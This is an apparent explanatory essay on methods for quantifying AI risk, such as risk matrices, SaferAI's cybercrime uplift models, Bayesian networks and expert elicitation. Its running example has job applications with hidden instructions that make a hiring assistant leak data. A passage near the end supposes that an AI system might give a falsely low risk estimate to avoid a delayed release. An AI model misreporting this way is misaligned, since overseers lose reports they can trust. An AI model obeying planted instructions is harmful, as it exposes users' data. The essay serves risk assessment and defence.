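When a team carries out the assessment, its members first rate each scenario separately. If their ratings differ widely, they compare assumptions and may revise them, in a procedure adapted from the Delphi method of consulting experts in rounds. They don't have to agree, and the team records the highest remaining estimate. According to PRA for AI's *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, the final report card likewise shows the highest risk level in each group of aspects.

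The designers want to avoid underestimating risk. One assessor may know of a path to harm that the others have missed, and averaging their ratings would dilute that assessor's higher rating. Averaging scenarios would cause a similar problem. If one scenario in a group rates 8 and nine others rate 2, the average is 2.6. Adding more trivial scenarios would lower the average further without making anything safer, while the maximum would stay at 8.

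However, the maximum doesn't show how many moderate risks a system has. One system might have a single dangerous scenario with a yearly probability of 5%, while another has 20 independent scenarios of the same probability and severity. The chance that at least one happens in a year is 5% for the first system and 64% for the second, yet both could show the same level on their report cards. Another output, the tallied risk matrix, shows the difference by counting the scenarios in each cell, and PRA for AI requires readers to consult it along with the report card. But the count depends partly on how finely the assessors divide their scenarios. Describing one leak in five slightly different ways would raise the count without changing the risk.

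Several small problems could also combine into a large one. NASA (2002) used PRA to examine severe accidents caused by several likely, almost harmless events, and found that these are often a greater threat to safety than a single rare disaster. A report card that keeps only the highest rating would not reflect the risk of such an accident unless an assessor had described the combination as a separate scenario.

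Keeping the highest estimate also means that the most pessimistic assessor sets the rating. Suppose each assessor has a 50% chance of choosing the right band, a 25% chance of choosing one band too high and a 25% chance of choosing one too low. If their errors are independent and they don't revise their ratings, a team of n people has a 1 − 0.75ⁿ chance of recording an estimate that is too high. That chance is 25% for one assessor, 58% for three and 76% for five. Comparing reasons should correct some of these errors, but a larger team would still tend to give the same system a higher rating. A company comparing two systems should therefore use the same team for both, or at least teams of the same size.

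The risk table makes this problem worse for the most extreme scenarios. Any scenario with at least 500 million deaths gets a risk level of 6 or more if its likelihood falls anywhere in levels 1 to 8, while a danger with a better than one in ten chance of killing 20 people gets a 5. Nobody has the data to distinguish odds of 1 in 100 million from odds of 1 in a trillion for a catastrophe that large. One assessor who describes a global catastrophe and won't call it practically impossible can therefore determine the system's highest score.

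### How risk matrices misrank dangers

A risk matrix is a table that combines a band of likelihood with a band of severity. Many industries use risk matrices. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) examined their mathematical properties and found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. They can give very different risks the same rating, and sometimes give the smaller risk the higher rating.

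The PRA for AI table can make the same mistake. Suppose the assistant's supplier is comparing two possible leaks:

| | Yearly probability | Damage | Average yearly loss | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak A | 9% | $190 million | $17.1 million | 4 |
| Leak B | 1.1% | $210 million | $2.3 million | 5 |

Leak A is about eight times as likely as leak B and would do almost as much damage. It still gets the lower rating, because its damage of $190 million falls just below the threshold for severity level 2. Leak B's slightly larger damage would not justify ranking it first, even for a supplier that worried mainly about extreme losses.

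*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example from Cox that uses an American military standard. One tank spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. The small spills total 52.5 pounds a week, but the standard's matrix rates them as medium risk and the weekly spill as high risk. Both kinds of spill count as frequent, so the rating depends on the size of a single spill.

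Matrices do worst when severe events are rare and mild events are common. A matrix with just two bands on each axis shows why. Suppose severity and frequency both run from 0 to 1, with the boundary between low and high at 0.5, and every hazard follows the rule

frequency = 0.75 − severity

A hazard with a severity of 0.6 and a frequency of 0.15 has a product of 0.09, and the matrix rates it medium because its severity is high. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 and a frequency of 0.35 has a larger product, 0.14, but the matrix rates it low because both values are below 0.5. When severity and frequency always add up to 0.75, as they do here, every hazard in the medium cells has a smaller product than every hazard in the low cell, so choosing at random would work better than following the matrix.

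This pattern is common in practice because safety measures tend to make the worst accidents rare. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for it in Canadian data on 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions. The more severe infections were much rarer, with a correlation of −0.81. The risks in the "low" category differed by a factor of 1,000, but the matrix did not rank any of the real low risks above a real medium one. They found a wrong ranking only after generating extra cases from a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that a matrix should inform a decision but not determine it.

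A single rating covers an even wider range in PRA for AI. If you multiply the ends of the likelihood and severity bands, risk level 4 includes scenarios with from 0.01 to 350 expected deaths, a factor of 35,000.

Some matrices also rank cells inconsistently. The Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Risk management* reports that most of the papers examined had this fault, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. PRA for AI has a similar problem. Its cell for likelihood 7 and severity 2 covers 0.2 to 70 expected deaths and is rated 5, while its cell for likelihood 4 and severity 4 covers 0.4 to 350 and is rated 4. The lower-rated cell has more expected deaths at both ends of its range, and its accidents would also kill far more people at once.

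Fixed boundaries can also distort spending on safeguards. A safeguard that cut the yearly probability of a severity 1 accident from 9% to 1.1% would leave its risk level at 4, while a much weaker one that cut it from 1.1% to 0.9% would lower the level to 3. Krisper describes a similar incentive to get under a boundary in a car safety standard, where a borderline judgement about how often drivers face a situation can halve the work needed to develop a product.

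### What bands do well

PRA for AI uses bands to avoid false precision. An assessor may have some reason to think the probability of an event that has never happened is between 1% and 10%, but none to choose 4% over 6%. A band also takes less time to agree on, which matters for a team with hundreds of scenarios to rate.

PRA for AI avoids some of the faults that Krisper lists. Many risk assessments number their categories and multiply the numbers, as if "severe" were exactly three times "minor". PRA for AI defines each level in odds or amounts of harm, and assessors look up the result in a table instead of multiplying. They must also write down their evidence, assumptions and how much the answer would change if an important assumption were wrong.

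As an alternative to bands, Krisper recommends estimating a plausible range for each input and running a Monte Carlo simulation. An assessor who thinks a probability lies between 3% and 30% can use that range, whereas the likelihood scale would split it between levels 7 and 8. Simulation still requires judgement, and its results can be misleadingly narrow, as they were in the loss-of-control preprint.

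For the hiring assistant, bands are most useful for sorting a long list of hazards quickly. Once the employer has test results for the filter and the reviewer, it should keep the numbers, because giving 0.05 and 0.3 leaks a year the same risk level would hide the difference that is the main reason to buy a different filter.

### How much testing the workbook has had

Assessors apply the framework using a spreadsheet, called a workbook. According to the release history of PRA for AI, the first version, 0.9.0-alpha, came out in October 2024 and the second in November 2024. The history also lists a third version, expected in June 2025, and a detailed case study of a foundation model as a future addition. No completed assessment of a real AI system appears to be public.

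Risk specialists from other industries reviewed the framework during its development, and their comments led to changes in the design. They liked that it breaks complex scenarios into steps and records uncertainty. They also recommended exercises to calibrate assessors before they start. The misplaced dice and coin examples make this calibration more pressing. Jackson and colleagues call the approach robust and defensible, but one of them, Anna Katariina Wisakanto, helped create it.

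These opinions do not show whether two teams would reach the same ratings. According to an international standard quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, users of risk matrices often disagree significantly. The designers could test this by having several independent teams assess the same system, then comparing the hazards they find and the levels they assign. Another group could search for hazards without the list, to show whether the list helps assessors find dangers they would otherwise miss. The likelihood ratings are harder to check because most of the scenarios are rare, but teams could start by predicting frequent events, such as how many emails the hiring assistant will send to a wrong address in a month.

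## Estimating the expected harm from AI misuse

Cybercrime suits numerical estimates better than most of the dangers that assessors rate in bands, because attacks are frequent and their costs can be measured in money. SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, chose cybercrime for one of the first attempts to calculate how much AI adds to a risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of attacks, from an amateur redirecting a company's payments to a state stealing weapon designs.

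Their method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that together represent the danger.
2. Break each scenario into factors that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate the harm without AI, called the baseline.
4. Choose measurements of AI ability, such as benchmark scores, that say something about the factors.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score.
6. Combine the answers into a distribution of annual harm.

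Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a kind of attack. There are far too many combinations to model, so the team kept those that were realistic, common in the past and different from one another. It also left out scenarios where it didn't expect AI to make a noticeable difference, so the number of scenarios that got worse is a poor measure of AI's effect on cybercrime as a whole.

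### Four factors

Every model uses the same formula:

annual harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

We can use the hiring assistant as an example by looking at it from the criminals' side. All the numbers are invented. Suppose ten criminals each make 40 attempts a year, sending job applications with hidden instructions to the many employers that use the assistant. In the event tree, an attempt succeeded with probability 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0025, and a leak cost $200,000. Now suppose the criminals get an AI system that writes the instructions for them.

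| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | 10 | 15 | × 1.5 |
| Attempts each per year | 40 | 60 | × 1.5 |
| Probability of success | 0.0025 | 0.01 | × 4 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $200,000 | none |
| Expected annual harm | $200,000 | $1.8 million | × 9 |

The ninefold increase in risk caused by access to the AI system is called the uplift. Estimating the factors separately shows where the uplift comes from. Here the larger part comes from attempts succeeding more often, so a better filter would help more than a limit on the number of applications.

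*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the SaferAI team, gives another reason for using numbers. If a model predicts ten times the damage and recorded losses barely change, everyone can see that something in the model is wrong. A prediction that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime is much harder to refute.

### Linking each step to a benchmark

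To estimate the probability of success, Murray and colleagues split each attack into steps. They take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 general aims, such as getting into a network or moving between its computers. A step goes into the model only if failing at it would end the attack. The whole attack succeeds only if every step does, so the rule from the event tree applies:

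P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

For each step, the experts estimate P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, B), the probability that the step works if the previous one did and the attacker has an AI system with benchmark score B. The estimate depends only on the previous step and B because an attacker who has completed the previous step must have completed all the earlier ones too. In the hiring example with AI, the three steps might have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which multiply to give the 0.01 in the table.

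The scores come from two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and the tasks can be ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench asks AI systems to find, exploit or repair 40 real security flaws for which companies paid rewards. Murray and colleagues use the BountyBench scores that measure how well AI systems find flaws. They tie each factor to one of the two benchmarks, although neither tests some important skills, such as deceiving people.

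The experts answer questions about an imaginary AI system that can solve every task up to a certain difficulty, but real systems can fail easier tasks and solve harder ones. The best BountyBench system that the team knew of in late 2025 had found five flaws, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in a list of 47 from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest flaws add up to 105, the closest total that doesn't exceed 113, so the team treated the system as able to find those 14, though it had found only two of them.

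### From ranges to a distribution

For each factor, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence, as a percentage, that the true value lies in that range. A program then searches for a probability curve that peaks at the best guess and has roughly that percentage of its area within the range.

For probabilities, Murray and colleagues use the beta distribution, which can't go below 0 or above 1. Two parameters, α and β, set its shape, and its mean is α / (α + β). For quantities such as the number of attackers they use the PERT distribution, a stretched beta distribution with a minimum *a*, a most likely value *m* and a maximum *b*. Its mean is

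(a + 4m + b) / 6

The curves for the hiring example might look like this:

| Factor, with AI | Distribution | Most likely value | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | PERT, 5 to 37 | 12 | 15 |
| Attempts each per year | PERT, 20 to 140 | 50 | 60 |
| Assistant obeys | Beta, α = 2, β = 18 | 0.056 | 0.1 |
| Filter misses the email | Beta, α = 2, β = 8 | 0.125 | 0.2 |
| Reviewer misses it | Beta, α = 5, β = 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
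| Damage per leak | PERT, $50,000 to $550,000 | $150,000 | $200,000 |

Experts tend to report the most likely value when asked for a single number. Multiplying the most likely values of the six factors gives about $310,000 a year, but multiplying their means gives $1.8 million. Most of the curves have a long tail on the high side, which raises the means but not the most likely values.

A Monte Carlo simulation, which the loss-of-control preprint used, draws a random value from each of the six curves, multiplies the values together, and repeats this thousands of times to produce the whole distribution. In this example, half of the results fall below about $0.9 million. About 5% fall below $0.1 million and 5% lie above $6 million.

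Murray and colleagues refine this approach by picking one expert at random for each round of their simulation and drawing every factor from that expert's curves. An expert who is pessimistic about one factor may well be pessimistic about the others, so mixing experts within a round would make the range too narrow, as separate draws did in the preprint.

The result describes uncertainty about the average yearly harm. It gives a 5% probability that this average exceeds $6 million, which differs from the chance of losing more than $6 million next year because next year's losses also depend on luck. Murray and colleagues accept that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds some amount, and that experts find it hard to allow for very rare, very costly attacks when they estimate an average.

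### What the nine models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI. The largest relative increase was for amateurs who use deceptive emails to redirect payments, because AI could already help them research victims and write them personalized emails. Expected harm rose further when the team assumed an AI system that could solve every task in both benchmarks, and the uncertainty usually grew too. The increases followed no clear pattern by skill level, so the models support neither the claim that AI mainly helps beginners nor the claim that it mainly helps experts.

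To see which factor drove each change, Murray and colleagues used Shapley values, a method for dividing a total among the things that jointly produced it. It switches the factors from their baseline values to their AI values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each one makes. When factors multiply, taking logarithms makes the order irrelevant, and the calculation shrinks to

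share of factor i = ln(Uᵢ / Bᵢ) / Σⱼ |ln(Uⱼ / Bⱼ)|

where *U* is a factor's mean with AI and *B* its baseline mean. In the hiring example, the probability of success gets ln 4 / ln 9 = 63% of the increase, the number of criminals and the number of attempts get about 18% each, and damage gets nothing. A factor that fell would have a negative share.

No single factor drove the increase across the nine models. A factor that dominated in one scenario could be unimportant or negative in another, though the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor. Knowing how much each factor contributed can also guide defenders within a scenario. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's later summary, describes how the order of the hardest steps changed in a model of ransomware attacks on small firms. Without AI, attackers were more likely to fail at gaining higher permissions than at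 moving between computers. With the AI of late 2025, moving between computers became harder than gaining permissions.

Expected harm fell in two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to how they estimated the effect of AI, using human experts for one scenario and language models simulating experts for the other eight. The models generated arguments that AI tools would hinder highly skilled attackers and sometimes mislead them. Their ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowers the mean even if nothing else changes.

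Suppose the baseline for damage runs from $50,000 to $550,000, with a most likely value of $150,000 and a mean of $200,000. A simulated expert then says that AI raises the most likely value to $160,000, but gives a range of only $110,000 to $210,000. The mean falls by 20%, to $160,000, even though the expert thinks attacks will get slightly worse. Three factors with the same problem would cut the expected harm almost in half. The two decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI makes these attacks less dangerous. The same effect lowered individual factors in three of the scenarios where total harm rose, so some of the increases may be too small.

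Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results can help with relative questions, such as which risks to tackle first. That is reasonable within a scenario, where every estimate relies on the same experts and baseline. Comparisons between scenarios are less reliable, because narrow ranges distort the results more when the baseline is more skewed. SaferAI has not yet tested the models against records of real attacks, though cybercrime is common enough to make such a test possible.

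### When a benchmark runs out

The estimates for current AI are already out of date. Murray and colleagues used the 55% that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored on Cybench. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which solved every Cybench task the company gave it on the first attempt, according to the website AI World. By then Anthropic had declared the benchmark saturated, meaning it was too easy to measure further progress.

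BountyBench is harder to judge because no scores for the newest models appear to be public. *BountyBench, ExploitBench, and the Defender's Edge* (2026), a blog post from June, still lists the 2025 results, in which the best systems found 12.5% of the flaws, exploited 67.5% and repaired 90%. Even in 2025, Murray and colleagues suspected that these results lagged behind the best AI and made their estimates too low.

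A factor tied to Cybench is now at its maximum, so it can't reflect further improvements in AI. Two systems that both solve every Cybench task get the same estimate, even if one is far more useful to a criminal. Meanwhile, AI has kept improving. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures progress by how long a human expert would need for the hardest cyber tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this time was doubling every 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then significantly exceeded the trend.

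Newer benchmarks leave more room for scores to rise, though not always much. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 93 on CVE-Bench and 83.6 on CyberGym, but at only 35 on ExploitGym, even with six hours per task. Switching benchmarks means consulting the experts again, which took SaferAI eight weeks and $10,000 for one scenario.

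It may be better to tie the factors to an estimate of ability based on several benchmarks. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses a statistical technique from educational testing to place tasks from easy and hard benchmarks on one scale of difficulty and AI systems on a matching scale of ability. When one benchmark becomes too easy, harder ones can extend the scale. The experts would still have to judge how a given level of ability would affect crime, and they would have no experience with systems at the highest levels.

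### The chance of an epidemic caused by one person

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the AI policy research nonprofit GovAI, applies similar reasoning to an epidemic that one person or a very small group causes on purpose. Unlike cybercrime, such an epidemic has no precedent, so the estimate can't start from a record of past cases.

Righetti starts from a hypothetical in which a controlled trial finds that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates with the necessary laboratory skills by ten percentage points, and a panel of experts finds that it also helps with planning. The model then calculates expected harm by multiplying estimates of how many people would be capable of an attack, how many of them would try in a given year, how many the authorities would stop, how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic, and how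 many people would die. The inputs come from past cases, comparisons with other fields, interviews and forecasts.

| | Without this AI | With this AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The brackets show 90% ranges. The increase is about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at roughly $100 billion. Both columns exclude any new safeguards that developers or governments might add in response.

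Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. Their medians were 0.1% and 0.6% a year, or 2,000 and 8,000 deaths, an increase about half the size of Righetti's. The two sets of estimates are close, given their wide ranges. But the reviewers were responding to a finished analysis, so their agreement is weaker evidence than separate estimates would have been.

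The central figures are also medians, but a policy based on expected deaths depends on the mean. The ranges extend much further above the medians than below them. If the uncertainty is roughly lognormal (symmetrical on a logarithmic scale), the mean is about four times the median. The increase would then be nearer 50,000 deaths a year than 12,000, with most of the difference coming from a small chance that the risk is far higher than Righetti's central estimate.

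It is hard to tell from experience which figure is closer to the truth, because 20 years without such an epidemic would be likely either way. The chance is 97% at 0.15% a year and 82% at 1.0%. The estimate is more useful for showing what people disagree about. Someone who finds 1.0% far too high can say whether they doubt the number of capable people, their willingness to attack or the chance of an epidemic, and then change that number to see how much the estimate changes.

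### Checking a threshold with a Bayesian network

A company or regulator might only need to know whether a new AI system raises the risk above a limit they have already set. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using a Bayesian network for this in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a paper from the University of California, Berkeley. A Bayesian network consists of a diagram, with arrows showing which variables influence which, and a table of conditional probabilities for each variable.

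Murray and colleagues also draw their models as Bayesian networks, but information runs through them in one direction, from a benchmark score to an amount of harm. They note that their networks can't answer other questions, such as how success at one step changes the odds at another. Jackson and colleagues want a network that updates the probabilities of all connected variables as it takes in new evidence, including tests, incidents and expert opinion.

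An example, again with invented numbers, shows how the updating works. A regulator will tolerate at most a 5% yearly chance of losing more than $5 million through hiring assistants. The chance is 10% if a new AI model can write hidden instructions as well as a specialist and 2% if it can't. Before any test, the regulator thinks there is a 20% probability that it can. The overall chance is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%, which is below the limit.

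The model then passes a test. Models with specialist ability pass it 90% of the time, and other models pass it 30% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of specialist ability:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.43

The overall chance of a large loss rises to 0.43 × 10% + 0.57 × 2% = 5.4%, which is above the threshold. But if weaker models passed the test 40% of the time instead of 30%, the probability of specialist ability would be 0.36 and the overall chance would be 4.9%, which is below it. Whether the company can release the system therefore depends on a guess about how often weaker models pass. Anyone who uses a network this way should vary the uncertain inputs and check whether the answer changes.

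Jackson and colleagues illustrate their proposal by turning a general worry about AI-written deceptive emails into a set of measurable variables. They acknowledge that such a network is hard to test because nobody has data on when a risk became intolerable. They suggest several partial checks, such as whether the network covers all the important variables, whether its results agree with other measures of risk and whether it would have predicted recent attacks. They also warn that companies may exaggerate threats in industry reports, an important source of data, to sell protection. The 5% limit is a choice for society and can't be calculated.

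They prefer Bayesian networks to Monte Carlo simulation partly because they think simulation usually needs established historical data. The SaferAI models show that the two can be combined. The network specifies which variables depend on which, experts provide probability distributions where data is missing, and the simulation calculates the results.

### Dependence, adaptation and missing scenarios

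SaferAI's formula treats its four factors as independent, but more profitable crimes attract more criminals. In the hiring example with AI, each criminal makes 60 attempts a year and succeeds at 1% of them. Suppose two cases are equally likely. In one, a leak does $100,000 of damage and five criminals take part. In the other, a leak does $300,000 of damage and earns more, which attracts 25 criminals. The averages are still 15 criminals and $200,000 of damage per leak, but the expected harm is $2.4 million a year instead of the $1.8 million found by multiplying the averages.

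A Bayesian network can include this kind of dependence if someone estimates it. The number of estimates grows quickly with the number of links. A variable that depends on five others, each with two possible states, needs a probability for each of the 32 combinations. The SaferAI team left such links out because it feared that experts would estimate the extra numbers badly. Righetti's model includes one such link in a simple form, by assuming that larger shares of some groups would try an attack in the scenario with AI.

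Defenders also react. The formula predicts nine successful thefts a year in the hiring example, but if the assistant's supplier closed the hole after the third, the harm would stop at about $600,000. Murray and colleagues hold defences constant because they think attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. They also assume that criminals have full use of the AI system, since determined attackers can often get around developers' safeguards. Righetti's figures also leave out new protections. Both sets of figures are better estimates of what could happen if nobody responded than of what will happen. The Berkeley proposal can account for new defences, but only after somebody has noticed them and updated the network.

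In the discussion below SaferAI's summary, one commenter argued that such reactions matter more than the details of each attack. The commenter suggested describing the AI system to experts and asking them directly how much damage it would do, since their answers would allow for the reactions. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, that they may each imagine a different scenario when asked a broad one, and that a single overall number wouldn't show which step to defend. The commenter still disagreed, arguing that if experts agree on every small question but not on the total, they disagree about how to combine the answers, and the formula hides this. Neither side had evidence from AI risk to settle the point. SaferAI would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the broad ones to check the detailed models.

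None of the three designs covers harm from scenarios it leaves out. Righetti's estimate, for example, excludes attacks by states. SaferAI's nine models don't include a self-spreading program that destroys data, although two such programs, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused some of the most expensive cyberattacks on record in 2017. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* puts the damage at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya, and estimates that worse versions could have cost around $100 billion. An event of that size could cause more harm than many years of ordinary ransomware.

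SaferAI could estimate part of this gap by comparing the sum of its nine baselines with total recorded losses from cybercrime. This would not help with attacks that are possible only with AI. Their baseline is zero, so the uplift cannot be expressed as a multiple of it, and an analyst would have to estimate the number of attackers and attempts from scratch.

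## Expert judgment as a source of probabilities

Analysts who have no records usually ask experts. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes a 1990 risk assessment of five American nuclear plants in which several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years.

AI risk models depend on expert judgment because nobody has data linking an AI system's test scores to the success of real attacks. Criminals rarely disclose their failures, and victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations. Researchers can run controlled trials that compare volunteers with and without AI, but they can't recruit a government's spies or test an AI system that doesn't exist yet.

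Jackson and colleagues reported in 2026 on a workshop where 22 experts discussed the open problems in AI risk modelling. They expect data on attacks without AI to become scarcer as AI becomes a routine part of crime. They also see expert judgment as partly a way to make up for weak tests of AI systems. It can't replace those tests, because experts struggle to give informed answers without test results or incident reports.

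### The IDEA protocol

In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer privately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. SaferAI used a variant called IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. It has four steps:

1. Each expert studies the question and privately gives a best guess, a lowest and highest value, and their confidence in that range.
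2. The experts see one another's answers and reasons, and a facilitator leads a discussion of the differences.
3. Each expert privately gives a second set of numbers.
4. The organisers combine the second estimates.

Suppose the employer asks three experts how often the email filter will miss a leak once the hiring assistant has obeyed hidden instructions. Two say 0.1, the figure the supplier advertises. The third has noticed that the filter and the assistant run on the same AI model, and says 0.6. The average is 0.27. After the third expert explains the problem, the other two raise their answers to 0.5, and the average becomes 0.53. This doubles the estimated number of leaks, from 0.13 to 0.27 a year. Using the first average would have given two-thirds of the weight to answers that did not account for the shared model.

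The first round is private so that the first person to speak doesn't influence everyone else's estimates. A private second round makes it easier to keep an unpopular view. Experts also choose their own range before stating their confidence in it, because earlier research on the protocol found that this reduces overconfidence.

Discussion can also lead experts to agree without new evidence. If the first two experts had moved to 0.3 just to be closer to the third, the answers would look more certain even though nobody had learned anything. Organisers should therefore keep the first-round answers and the reasons for each change.

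### Nine experts and 50 questions

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked on a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, and estimated each of its ten factors for five levels of AI ability. In each round, every expert answered 50 questions, giving 200 numbers plus written reasons. Murray and colleagues provided forecasting advice and practice exercises to help those who were not used to estimating probabilities. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, led the discussion.

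Some answers suggest that the task was too demanding. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline without AI and gave a figure three times lower. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of AI ability on one factor.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts were less sure of themselves when they disagreed with the group. They calculated the correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and the distance of the expert's best guesses from the group's average. A correlation near 1 means the expert gave the widest ranges on the answers where their best guess was furthest from the average, and a correlation near 0 means the two were unrelated. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

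An expert with a low correlation may be overconfident, or may have good reasons that the others lack. The test can't distinguish between these because it compares experts with one another and not with the truth. For the same reason, close agreement among all nine would not show that they were right.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI system became more capable. Part of the reason may be that a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit.

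The choice of experts can matter as much as the protocol. An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), asked two panels how likely attackers were to develop working malware with AI systems of different abilities. Lorenz and Fritz calculate that the panels' answers differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. In relative terms, such a gap grows quickly when an attack has several steps. If one panel put each of three steps at 60% and the other at 43%, the first would give the whole attack a 22% chance of success and the second 8%.

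### Language models in place of experts

For the scenarios without a human panel, SaferAI had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. It also ran the model on the ransomware scenario, where the model's probabilities differed from the human experts' by within 6% on average and at most 15%. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than theirs. Because the formula multiplies the factors, these differences compounded, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's. The model also sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI system, which makes no sense when that system can do everything the weaker one can.

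Agreement with humans is a limited test because the humans may be wrong. Lorenz and Fritz therefore also used questions with known answers. They hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a panel of simulated experts to estimate it from the other systems' scores. With two leading models from 2025, the estimates had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores and average errors of about five percentage points. The simulated experts were worse at judging their own uncertainty, and their ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

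These correlations don't show that language models can estimate the risk of a real attack, which is much harder than predicting a missing test score from similar scores. Most of the accuracy also came from knowing which AI systems had taken the test. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the systems and the benchmarks, the estimates on two of the three benchmarks no longer tracked the true scores. Developers most need estimates for new AI systems, which have no reputation to go on.

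Five simulated experts are less diverse than five people. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's ransomware study, the answers from different characters simulated with the same model differed by only 2.4 percentage points in the first round, and 0.5 points after the characters had seen a summary of the group's answers. Using different models for the same character produced differences of more than four points in both rounds. An organiser who wants a second opinion should therefore use a different model as well as a different character.

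One of the gaps between people and language models came from the wording of a question. Lorenz and Fritz told the simulated experts that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that those who pay lose $550,000, and asked them about the size of the ransom. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, the average over all victims. When Lorenz and Fritz made clear that they meant the amount lost by those who pay, one model's answers came within 6% of the human median. The mistaken starting point is 70% below the right one, which matches the largest gap that SaferAI found between its language model and its experts. That may be a coincidence, but organisers should check the wording of a question before they attribute a gap to the estimator.

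### Asking AI to estimate the risk of AI

Using language models as experts on AI risk is circular, because the estimator is the same kind of system as the one under assessment. For example, the employer might ask the model behind the hiring assistant how often it would follow hidden instructions. If the model can't detect cleverly hidden instructions, it is likely to underestimate how often it would follow them.

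Language models learn about AI risk partly from published forecasts, so when they agree with those forecasts, they may just be repeating them, as was partly the case in the loss-of-control preprint.

Jackson and colleagues also raise the possibility that more capable systems will recognise when they are being evaluated and give biased answers. A system might have a reason to give a low risk estimate if it understood that a high one could delay its release. Human experts can have conflicts of interest too, but organisers can ask them to declare their employers and investments.

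The circularity matters less for questions about the outside world, such as how many companies keep usable backups. For questions about AI itself, organisers can compare models from different developers, test them on questions with known answers, and have people review the results. Models from different developers can still make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people who answered separately. Jackson and colleagues add that policymakers may distrust an AI system's estimate even if it is accurate.

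### Many narrow questions or one direct question

In the online discussion of SaferAI's summary, the critic who favoured a direct question about total damage also argued that SaferAI's formula omits a few factors that could each change the total enormously. Even accurate answers to narrow questions would not account for these omissions. The critic's list includes the reactions of attackers and defenders, government intervention if losses rise quickly, and kinds of attack that only AI makes possible. Defenders could also use AI to find flaws in their own software, which would reduce the damage if they repaired the flaws in time.

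The AI hiring example shows how the formula could hide disagreement. Suppose two experts accept all four factors, and so seem to agree on $1.8 million a year. If the employer asked them directly for the annual figure, one might say $600,000 because the supplier would close the hole after three leaks, and the other might say $5 million because the first thefts would attract imitators.

SaferAI replied that direct questions can also conceal disagreement. Two experts might both answer $1.8 million, one because they expect nine ordinary leaks and the other because they see a 10% chance of a single $18 million theft. The first would want a better filter, while the second might want to limit how many files the assistant can open.

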